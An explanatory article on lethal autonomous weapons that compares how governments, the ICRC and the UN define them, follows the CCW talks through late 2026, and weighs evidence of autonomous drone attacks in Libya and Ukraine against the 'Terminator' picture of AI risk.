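# Disbelief in autonomous weapons and the "Terminator" picture of AI risk

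## What autonomous weapons are, and the films they are compared with

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Journalists and campaigners often call such weapons "killer robots". Governments have discussed limits on them at the United Nations since 2014, and people who ask for limits have often been told that the whole subject is science fiction. The reference is usually to *The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about a machine that hunts a woman through Los Angeles, and to its sequels.

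How fair that reply is depends a lot on what kind of weapon a person pictures. Someone who imagines a walking metal skeleton will disagree with someone who imagines a gun wired to a camera about much of what follows.

### What the weapon does

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, had to explain autonomy to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. He recounts in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that he compared the weapon to a chess program. People write the program and a person presses start, but nobody tells it what moves to make. The game soon reaches positions that no one has ever seen, and the program calculates from the board where to move and which pieces to take. Russell means the same thing by autonomy in a weapon. The attack depends on what the machine's camera picks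 up after launch, which the operator did not know when sending it out. A chess program plays without awareness or malice, and a weapon can work just as well without them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radar signal. The weapon attacks when those readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of object, such as the shape and infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. The user has therefore chosen the type of object to strike, but does not know which one the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's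 adviser Neil Davison asks how the user can be sure that a matching shape is a military vehicle and not a civilian car.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) points out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, because fixed rules and simple triggers can produce autonomous behaviour. AI lets a weapon recognise more things and work in more places.

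Russell writes that the chess program "makes the decisions", but the ICRC resists that language for weapons. In its view, a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and must judge whether the attack is lawful and answer for it. The difference is mostly one of wording, since both accept that no person picks the particular target. The ICRC doesn't want people to conclude from this that nobody is responsible.

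States do not yet have a commonly agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to UNODA, so Russell goes too far in calling "select and engage targets without further human intervention" the UN definition. But the legal scholar Aurel Sari (2026) finds that most definitions are based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and the US Defense Department's wording is very close to Russell's.

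### Neighbours and borderline cases

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person flies it and decides when it attacks. For the ICRC, a weapon does not become autonomous by steering itself for part of the journey, by "locking on" to a target that someone has already chosen, or by using software that only advises a human on what to attack. Davison writes that militaries and weapon developers want to add the autonomous use of force to armed drones that people now control remotely. If they do, two drones could look identical from the ground when only one of them is an autonomous weapon.

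The ICRC classes landmines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons". A pressure mine has a sensor and a very crude target profile (enough weight on the plate), and no human intervenes between the footstep and the explosion. It is a borderline case because of the verb "select", since a mine does not search for anything or compare one candidate with another. A reader who took the chess program as the model might well want to leave it out. The ICRC includes it because the victim sets off the weapon and the person who laid it cannot know who the victim will be, which is the feature that worries the organisation. The harm that mines did to civilians led many states to ban the anti-personnel kind in 1997.

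Russell and the ICRC also differ, in more than wording, over anti-missile systems. A close-in weapon system, carried by many warships, detects an incoming missile and shoots it down, with very little time for anyone to approve the shot. The ICRC counts these systems, or at least some of their modes, as autonomous weapons, while noting that human supervisors can generally cancel or suspend an attack. Russell agrees that they are autonomous but leaves them out of his argument because they are "not lethal, since their targets are missiles and not humans". The ICRC classifies weapons by how they work, while Russell also considers what they attack. People who claim that militaries have used autonomous weapons safely for decades are probably relying on the ICRC's broader class, while those who call the weapons new probably have something closer to Russell's in mind.

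The hardest case to classify is the loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area and then dives on a target. Such weapons first appeared in the 1980s. According to UNODA, either an operator on the ground or the munition's own sensors may locate the target. The munition meets the definition of an autonomous weapon if its sensors choose the target, but is a guided weapon that can wait if an operator does. Its name and photograph are not enough to tell which it is. If a model offers both modes, the manual is not enough either, because the answer depends on how the crew set it that day.

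### The Terminator films

In *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet is a computer network that the United States military has put in charge of its defences. When it becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Its machines then hunt the survivors. When the human resistance, led by John Connor, is about to win, Skynet sends a Terminator back to 1984 to kill John's mother, Sarah, before he is born. The Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, is a metal skeleton covered in living flesh. It has only Sarah's name, so it hunts down the Sarah Connors listed in the telephone book. A soldier from the future dies protecting her, and she crushes the machine in a hydraulic press. In the second film, Skynet sends a shape-shifting model to kill John as a boy, and the resistance sends back a captured, reprogrammed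 Terminator of the older type to protect him. This Terminator saves John, helps to wreck the laboratory whose research would have led to Skynet, and finally has Sarah lower it into molten steel so that nobody can rebuild Skynet from its parts.

The assassin in "The Terminator" would count as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, as would a landmine. Skynet's awakening and its hostility to humanity drive the plot, but neither is part of the definition. Russell writes that a conscious, malicious Skynet "has never been a real problem".

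### The UN convention and its consensus rule

The diplomatic argument has mostly taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols contain the rules for each category of weapon. There are five protocols so far, including one on blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mainly wanted a sixth protocol.

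The 128 member states of the CCW decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes only if no state objects. The rule has merit, since a treaty that all the main military powers have accepted is worth more than one they ignore, and this process produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995. But it also gives the most reluctant government the most bargaining power. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines outright ended up negotiating their 1997 treaty outside the CCW.

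The CCW took up autonomous weapons quickly. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban. (The report came before the 2013 UN warning that Russell's essay says it grew out of.) In February 2013 Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell asking him to support a new campaign, and raised the possibility that robots could mistake children with toy guns for combatants. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, launched that April. The CCW held its first talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In July 2015 Russell and others released an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed. *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell helped to make, premiered at a CCW meeting in November 2017. The talks were still going on in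 2023, when the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

That made the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, look like a deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had asked it to launch negotiations on a protocol. Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that they planned twenty-five days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft at the end. On the opening day Guterres urged delegates to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to the UN News story in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

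The conference did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the CCW's expert group will draft it in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. JURIST attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which held that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

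Løvold, who writes for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though no longer necessarily a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words that Guterres had asked for on Monday were gone. Negotiators announced the compromise at 4:30, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The hour-by-hour detail comes from Løvold,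 who is not neutral, but the Associated Press and NPR confirm the outcome.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while granting that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem defensible, because the expert group now has to produce a text, but any one state can still refuse to make it binding.

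### Three separate questions

A person who calls autonomous weapons science fiction may doubt that anyone can build them, that anyone is using them, or that they will do much harm. Answering each doubt requires different evidence, and people easily shift from one to another.

Whether people can build an autonomous weapon is an engineering question. A weapon is technically feasible if known methods are enough to make it. A feasible weapon may still not have been built, may not work reliably and may be unlawful to use.

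Whether militaries use autonomous weapons depends on the definition. If mines and missile defences count, militaries have used them for a long time. Reports from the Review Conference differ slightly on drones that find and strike targets by themselves. The Associated Press relayed activists' statements that such drones had been used in a few instances but not widely, while NPR's correspondent wrote that humans remained in control "for now".

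The amount of harm autonomous weapons would do is a forecast, and answering yes to both of the other questions would not settle it. It depends on how many weapons people build, who gets them and what they attack. Governments that defend autonomy in weapons, including those of the US and Britain, have argued that better target recognition would spare civilians. Russell replies that this assumes armies would use the new weapons much as they use piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and in more confused settings, civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon was more accurate than the one it replaced.

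## What "technically feasible" means, and what the record shows

Around 2015, some informed people thought it was already possible to build an autonomous weapon, while others thought it would take another twenty or thirty years. Part of the disagreement was about engineering, but much of it came from the word "feasible", which people use for at least five different claims.

The weakest sense in which an autonomous weapon is "technically feasible" is that its components exist. Someone has demonstrated each thing the weapon would have to do, perhaps in separate machines that have nothing to do with war. Showing that a prototype works is harder, because one team must combine the components into a weapon that can find and hit a target on a test range. An army has fielded the weapon once its units take it into combat. It may still not be reliable and lawful enough to use, since armies have fielded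 many weapons that were neither. A weapon that works when built by the dozen may also be too expensive or fiddly for a factory to produce in the hundreds of thousands.

A weapon is technically feasible, in the strict sense, if it can be built with known methods. Existing components are evidence of this, and a working prototype proves it. People often assume, without noticing, that "feasible" also means the weapon can be fielded, is reliable or can be mass-produced.

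Stuart Russell distinguished several senses of "feasible" in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Crowder 2017). He said the technology was "already essentially feasible" because engineers knew how to do every part of the job. A good team would need a few months, he said, to build a single quadcopter that could fly into a building, recognise a particular person's face and hand over a rose. A miniature, mass-produced weapon would take longer, but he guessed less than two years if a government ran a wartime crash programme. A reader who remembered only "already feasible" might find no such weapon on a battlefield in 2017 and decide that Russell was exaggerating. An officer who said that such weapons were not ready might mean that they would hit the wrong things too often, and still agree with Russell that engineers knew how to do each part.

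### Russell's component argument

Russell made his fullest case for feasibility to diplomats in Geneva in 2015. As he tells it in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he went through what an autonomous weapon needs and asked whether each item existed.

Russell concluded that all the component technologies for an autonomous weapon existed by 2015 and "would not be difficult to put together". The weapon needs a platform that moves, and small quadcopters, fixed-wing aircraft, self-driving vehicles and armed boats already existed. It has to perceive its surroundings, and self-driving cars already used software that could track people and vehicles in video. Other robots could explore and map a neighbourhood or the inside of a building. The weapon also has to make tactical decisions, and Russell pointed to programs that play multiplayer video games and, again, to self-driving cars. Finally, it has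 to be lethal, and remotely piloted drones already carried missiles and guns.

His list of platforms included skeletal humanoid robots, "if you must", and they are the only item that still looks doubtful. Muir (2026) writes in *Forget the Terminator* that armies of humanoid robots are beyond current capabilities, and that a Terminator would probably need major advances in steering, hydraulics and compact power. People who call autonomous weapons science fiction therefore have a point about the Terminator's body, but a quadcopter gets to most places faster, and no weapon needs a humanoid body.

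It is hard to dispute that the components existed, since anyone could check, but the claim that they would be easy to combine is a judgement and less certain. Pedestrians crossing a street do not hide from cars, whereas soldiers use camouflage and jam radio signals. Even self-driving cars, which had most of their components in 2015, needed years more work before companies could run them as driverless taxis.

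Russell answers that an autonomous weapon is easier to build than a self-driving car. He says the car "cannot make any mistakes", while a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough by military standards. Talking to Crowder, he put the threshold at 90%, then added that even 50% would be fine. A good deal of the argument depends on this tolerance for failure. If armies will accept a weapon that often fails, rough integration of existing parts may be enough; otherwise, there is still a gap between having the components and having a usable weapon.

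### What sending three weapons does and does not fix

Russell adds that anyone worried about failures could send three weapons instead of one. Each fails with probability 0.2, so if the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and at least one succeeds 99.2% of the time. With the 50% weapon, three would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, and it would take seven to get past 99%.

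However, three copies of the same weapon are unlikely to fail independently. They run the same software and face the same smoke, camouflage netting or evening light, so whatever fools one will often fool the others. As an invented example, suppose each weapon still succeeds 80% of the time, but on 15% of missions some condition defeats every copy, and only the remaining failures are independent. Three weapons then succeed about 85% of the time, rather than the 99.2% expected if all failures were independent. Sending thirty would not help, because all thirty would fail on those 15% of missions.

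The calculation also treats every failure as harmless. Sending another weapon can make up for one that lands in an empty field, but not for one that attacks a farmer. Each extra weapon also adds to the risk for bystanders. If each has a 5% chance of attacking the wrong person, three weapons whose errors are independent have about a 14% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.95³). The expected number of wrongful attacks is three times that for a single weapon, whether or not the errors are independent.

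Zachary Kallenborn, who researches drone swarms, raised the same worry about much larger numbers in *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), a conversation with Russell for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. Even an error rate of one in a thousand means that ten drones in a swarm of 10,000 go wrong. Militaries also want the drones to share information, which makes a swarm useful but can let one drone's mistake about what it has seen spread to all 10,000.

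Russell was describing what armies would accept when he spoke of 80%, and in the same conversation he said that accidental killing of civilians remained a real concern. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and a single success rate cannot show whether a weapon complies. A weapon that succeeds 80% of the time might be lawful against a warship on the open sea but unlawful in a market, where civilians could be nearby when it fails.

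### Libya, 2020

For several years the standard example of an autonomous weapon in combat was the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. The example comes from a UN Panel of Experts report on Libya, published in March 2021. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the main passage. In spring 2020, the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government broke out of Tripoli and pushed back General Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions.

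The "or" could mean that aircraft flown from crewed ground stations did all the hunting, which would fit "remotely engaged" well. In its next sentence, the panel describes the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes a capability and doesn't establish that the weapons attacked that way on any particular day. KPBS (2021) pointed out that the Kargu-2 can also fly under manual control.

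Whether the weapon killed anyone is just as unclear. According to KPBS, the panel did not explicitly say that autonomous weapons had killed people, and *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, reads the text the same way. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) agreed that it was unclear whether anyone had died, but interpreted the experts as implying that soldiers probably had. That seems a fair reading of a passage about hunting down a retreating army, but it does not connect a death to a Kargu-2 that was choosing its own targets.

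People tend to drop the uncertainty when they retell the story. In his essay, Russell writes that Kargus "autonomously" hunted down Haftar's soldiers. He added the adverb and left out the panel's "or".

*Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is more careful. It criticizes the "scant technical detail" and guesses that the drones could pick out moving objects, and perhaps tell people from cars, but could not weigh one objective against another or apply the law. Operators had also programmed the mission, which is a form of human control. UNIDIR therefore places the drones somewhere between killer robots and dumb weapons. That verdict depends partly on a demanding idea of autonomy, since the ICRC's definition does not require a weapon to weigh objectives. The Libyan report is decent evidence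 that someone had fielded a weapon with an autonomous mode, but it does not establish that anyone used that mode.

### Radars and ships

Some autonomous weapons are much older than the Kargu, and their targets are easier to recognise. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban, describes the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. A person sends it to an area where the enemy may switch on an air-defence radar. The Harpy circles there by itself and, if its sensor detects a radar, dives into it without a person choosing that specific radar. Sparrow also describes an American anti-ship missile that a crew fires towards a group of enemy ships. The missile compares the ships with stored profiles and attacks the most valuable one.

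Russell told the Future of Life Institute that the Harpy meets all the criteria for a lethal autonomous weapon. He had just defined such weapons in terms of human targets, whereas the Harpy attacks radars, though these usually have crews. Feasibility depends on the type of target. Autonomous attacks on objects that broadcast their position, or stand out on an empty sea, were possible well before the diplomats met. It is harder to attack people and vehicles that a camera must pick out among many others, and most of the evidence about such attacks comes from Ukraine.

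### What people and software each decided in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine constantly lose contact with their pilots because both sides jam radio signals. The common remedy is software that locks onto a vehicle the pilot has picked out on the screen and steers the drone through the last stretch, even if the link fails. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale by the summer of 2026. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because the pilot chooses the target.

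The defence analyst Charles Forrester describes a further step to Muir. He says that when some Russian drones lose their link to the pilot, the onboard software takes over, looks for something like a tank in the area people have chosen to attack, and dives on it. People have also chosen the kind of target, but the software picks the individual tank. A drone may therefore take off under a pilot's control and become an autonomous weapon during the flight.

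The most dramatic report, which became public only in June 2026, concerns a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about the middle of 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays the account. Ukrainian operators reportedly launched ten drones and switched them to "Terminator mode". The drones then cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. People chose the place, time and mode, but nobody approved the individual targets. If this happened as described, it is the clearest case, because the software was selecting human beings. But Kyiv has not confirmed the account, and it comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer in Ukraine's defence industry who has some reason to make drones sound advanced.

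Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but it does test them. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. It adds that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks.

The best-documented case happened in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets (a 19-year-old student), Oleksii Svirin (41) and Roman Karpii (48). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports what Ukrainian officials and specialists told The New York Times. They said operators had sent the drone to the station, where its software was to select a target on the final approach. Its developers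 had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded before reaching them. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Meduza explains why the Ukrainian experts thought no pilot was involved. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six of them flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. Investigators found a small commercial Nvidia computer inside the wrecks, a model that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed what kinds of object it would attack.

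Ukraine is a party to the war and has an interest in the story, but this is still much better evidence than anyone has produced for Libya. Reporters photographed the computers in two wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. But those wrecks came from other drones in the attack. The Times did not show the remains of the drone that killed the three people, so the evidence about the type of drone is stronger than the evidence about that particular one.

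Headlines called the weapon "fully autonomous", as in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Sparrow told Jacobin that he was not sure this was right, because a person had decided to attack gas tanks, chosen the petrol station and launched the drone at it, which left the machine without "an enormous amount of choice". It reminded him of the Ukrainian drones that chase a target after an operator has designated it. He is right that the software had little to decide. But the operator of those drones has seen the target before the drone attacks it, and here no person had picked out a particular tank. That is enough to meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, though the drone did about as little selection as a weapon can while still meeting it.

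The deaths also show why success rates mislead. The flight failed as an attack on propane tanks. A planner who counted it among the 20% that do not work and sent more drones would not have counted the three people it killed.

Other recent reports fit the definition less well. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. She writes that Russian drones and cruise missiles can now navigate without satellites and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. "Guidance" could mean either ability. People chose to attack Kyiv, but her report does not establish that software chose what to hit there. The same day, Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announced the "World's First AI-Controlled UGV Mission" (a UGV is an uncrewed ground vehicle).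 The AI was a navigation system that a Ukrainian brigade had tested in combat, and navigation is a different task from choosing whom to attack.

AI can also contribute to killing without any autonomous weapon. Muir distinguishes software inside a weapon from software that analyzes drone video, phone intercepts and satellite images and proposes targets to a person, who makes the final decision. He links the second kind to the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. A person approved that strike, which Muir says killed 120 children, forty times the death toll in Zaporizhzhia.

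The war has also changed the likely reason for building these weapons. Russell told Crowder in 2017 that there was "no real reason" to make small numbers of them autonomous. He argued that human pilots would be more effective, and that an army would need autonomy only if it wanted tens of thousands of drones and could not find enough pilots. But the reports from Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia describe groups of ten and about six drones. Jamming explains this better than scale does, because a pilot cannot control a drone whose signal is blocked. Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute in 2021 that jamming was an incentive for autonomy. Armies therefore had a reason to use autonomous drones long before anyone could make hundreds of thousands of them.

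### Why outsiders find it hard to tell

Nearly every case here depends on someone's account of how a machine worked internally. A witness or a video can show that a drone dived, but not whether a pilot, a lock-on system or target-selecting software triggered the dive. In a war that Azerbaijan fought, a version of the Harpy destroyed a school bus reportedly carrying soldiers. Russell, who knows these weapons well, could tell the Future of Life Institute only that the bus "certainly didn't look like a tank" and that people still disputed why the weapon had hit it.

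Wreckage provides limited evidence of whether a drone was choosing its own target. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end of the flight, but the drone may have been flying without radio contact to a fixed point that its operator entered before launch. Code for recognising propane tanks makes it much more likely that the drone was choosing a target. But the drone in Zaporizhzhia hit no tank, and nobody can tell from the outside whether its software had selected one when something went wrong. Investigators were also lucky that the drone's memory was readable, since Russia could encrypt it in the next batch.

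Records are also scarce because some weapons have little or no data link. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, such a weapon may leave no operator logs or video feed, so even the army that launched it may struggle to reconstruct an attack. The article adds that a software update can extend a weapon's capabilities within a week. An inspection done before the update would not cover the new capabilities, even though the drone would look the same from the outside.

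The people who do know have reasons to mislead. A government may deny autonomous attacks to avoid legal trouble, or accuse its enemy of them. Companies are tempted to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. Russell noted in 2021 that STM's advertising for the Kargu promised autonomous attack and face recognition, which is evidence of what the company wanted to sell. When India displayed 75 drones at an army parade and described them as autonomous, Kallenborn doubted how autonomous they were. So we can't tell how common autonomous attacks are from the small number of confirmed cases or from manufacturers' claims.

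### How the forecasts turned out

Russell reports four forecasts in Issues in Science and Technology. He chose them himself and wanted to show that the long ones were foolish, so they may not be representative.

| Who, and when | Forecast | Date implied | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel Peace laureates, by 2015 | "could be developed within 20 to 30 years" | About 2035 to 2045 | Too slow |
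| Russell's robotics colleagues, about 2015 | "18 months, tops" | About late 2016 | Plausible for a prototype, years too early for use in war |
| Britain's Ministry of Defence, by 2015 | "probably achievable now" | Already | Right, but a modest claim |
| The Russian ambassador to the UN talks, November 2017 | "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years" | 2042 to 2047 | Wrong, unless he meant only miniature drones |

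Britain's Ministry of Defence made the most accurate forecast, largely because its forecast was the least ambitious. It predicted only some degree of autonomy in some scenarios, and the Harpy already met that description.

The roboticists were estimating how long the work would take once someone paid for it, not predicting a date. Russell's 2017 estimate of under two years for a mass-produced weapon therefore doesn't contradict theirs, even though their eighteen months would already have run out by then. STM unveiled the Kargu the same year, so the roboticists were perhaps not far off about a prototype. As a prediction of use in war, their estimate would have been badly wrong. The test near Chasiv Yar, if it took place, came nine years after the Geneva meeting, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia came eleven years after it.

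The ambassador made his remark angrily after Russell's presentation at the meeting where *Slaughterbots* premiered, asking, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" In the 2021 podcast, Russell gives the ambassador's figure as 20 or 30 years. The ambassador may have been thinking of the film's palm-sized drones, which recognise faces and attack in great numbers. No one has yet documented such drones in a war. But his forecast was wrong about autonomous weapons in general when he made it, because the Harpy already existed. Within nine years it had also proved wrong about camera-guided weapons, and if the Ukrainian investigators are right, his own country's forces had used them.

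The campaigners' forecast of "within 20 to 30 years" literally allows for any earlier date, so events have not refuted it. Russell took it as an estimate, as most people would, and could not understand why the arms control community insisted on it when his colleagues were talking about months. Critics accused the campaigners of science fiction, yet their forecast had erred on the side of caution. That caution did little to help them in Geneva, where the ambassador used almost the same number of years as a reason not to discuss the weapons at all.

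## How governments define the weapon, and how they use the film

When the Russian ambassador called autonomous weapons science fiction in 2017, he committed himself to a forecast in years. A government can avoid making a forecast by defining "autonomous" so that no existing weapon qualifies. If an autonomous weapon has to understand its orders as an officer would, or be aware of itself, then nobody has built one and nobody knows how to. The government can truthfully say that none exist, promise never to build one and see no need for a law. Its promise does not cover a drone that finds a tank by itself and dives on it, because the drone does not meet the definition.

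### Britain's definition

Delegates to the 2015 UN meeting on autonomous weapons disagreed about whether any existed. Some argued that existing systems already qualified, while Britain argued that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist, according to *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

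The British position rests on a definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual for commanders and planning staff. It says an autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system perceives its surroundings, chooses among several courses of action to bring about a desired state, and does not depend on human oversight. By contrast, an "automated" system responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the result. By this standard, the ministry wrote, fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were "not likely to be for many years, if at all". Britain had none and did not intend to develop any.

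Britain's Ministry of Defence told staff to take particular care with the terms "autonomous" and "automated" when talking to outsiders and the media, because British policy on autonomous weapons and Britain's interpretation of international law both depended on these terms. It also warned that manufacturers often call a product autonomous when the British military would call it automated.

The British ministry listed the Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, as automated, but the United States could class it as autonomous. Tom Watts studies autonomy in American weapons at Royal Holloway, University of London. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which he submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in 2023, he notes that US delegates to the CCW have used the phrase "defensive autonomous weapon systems" for air defences. He also writes that in automatic mode the Phalanx needs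 no immediate human supervision and can reportedly track six missiles at a time.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) said that academics and "popular science fiction" had tentatively explored the ethics of automated and autonomous systems, and that people were only then starting to need real-world answers.

### Germany and the United States

Germany set a different and arguably higher threshold. In a 2018 statement to the CCW, it said a weapon must have the ability to learn and develop self-awareness to be called autonomous. This definition describes Skynet quite well, but there is no agreed test for self-awareness in a machine, so an inspector could not tell whether a weapon met it.

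The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not require the weapon to understand anything. The directive has a separate category for "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups". Watts gives homing munitions as an example.

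A broad definition requires little of a government if the rule attached to it is loose, so the breadth of a definition does not reliably show whether a government accepts regulation. The United States counts many weapons as autonomous but opposes a treaty. Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for the weapons it defines without banning them. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that Watts calls ambiguous and possibly elastic.

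### One munition under four definitions

Suppose an operator sends a loitering munition with no radio link over a stretch of front line to look for tanks. Its software, trained on pictures of tanks, detects two and directs the munition to dive on one, though no person has seen either.

The fourth definition in the table comes from the *Rolling text* (2025), which records the wording that members of the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally accepted.

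| Definition | Test for autonomy | Verdict on the munition |
|---|---|---|
| British doctrine, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent and decides on a course of action | Not autonomous |
| German statement, 2018 | Can learn and develop self-awareness | Not autonomous |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Selects and engages targets without further intervention | Autonomous |
| CCW expert group, December 2025 | Identifies, selects and engages a target without an operator's intervention | Autonomous, unless states later exclude this type |

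The British definitions are the hardest to apply to this munition. It does not understand why the army wants tanks destroyed, so it fails the test for autonomy. But it does not fit the description of an automated system very well either. Its software learned to recognise tanks from pictures, so it contains no list of rules that an officer could read, and the operator cannot predict which of the two tanks it will hit. The ministry's two categories left out roughly the kind of weapon that investigators later described in Zaporizhzhia.

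In a footnote to the same manual, the UK Ministry of Defence excluded from its definition of unmanned aircraft any system whose main purpose is to deliver a warhead and which nobody expects to recover. Britain's assurance that it had no "armed autonomous aircraft systems" would therefore not have applied to most loitering munitions, whatever their software could do. When Britain repeated the assurance in 2022, Watts asked for clarification because British forces had ordered the Switchblade 300, an American loitering munition. The manufacturer says an operator must approve each Switchblade strike, though its officials have claimed that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

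The American definition is ambiguous too. A lawyer could argue that "the tanks on that stretch of front" are a specific target group, which would make the munition semi-autonomous. This argument seems weak, because the operator chose a description and not a group of actual tanks, but the wording leaves room for it. The expert group's text rules it out by stating that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set the parameters of the target.

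### The case for a high threshold

The Phalanx, whose automatic mode is only for self-defence, provides the best argument for a demanding definition. A treaty that banned every weapon able to select and engage a target would ban the Phalanx too, and navies that rely on it would keep their governments from signing. A demanding definition excludes such systems from the start, so diplomats can concentrate on machines that would really make their own decisions, which are what most people fear.

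A ban on such machines might also be easy to agree on, since few armies would want them. The UK Ministry of Defence thought that commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely to want" weapons that would take decisions away from them. Predictability also matters because, if an officer knows what an automated weapon will do, it is fairly clear who is responsible for the result.

British policy did not depend entirely on the definition, either. The ministry promised that all British weapons would stay under human control, and it expected armed aircraft on long missions in complex settings to keep a two-way data link with the people responsible for them. That would rule out a drone with no antennas. But the ministry also accepted that weapons might run in automatic mode if a person had set the parameters, and whoever sent the Russian drone to the petrol station had set its parameters.

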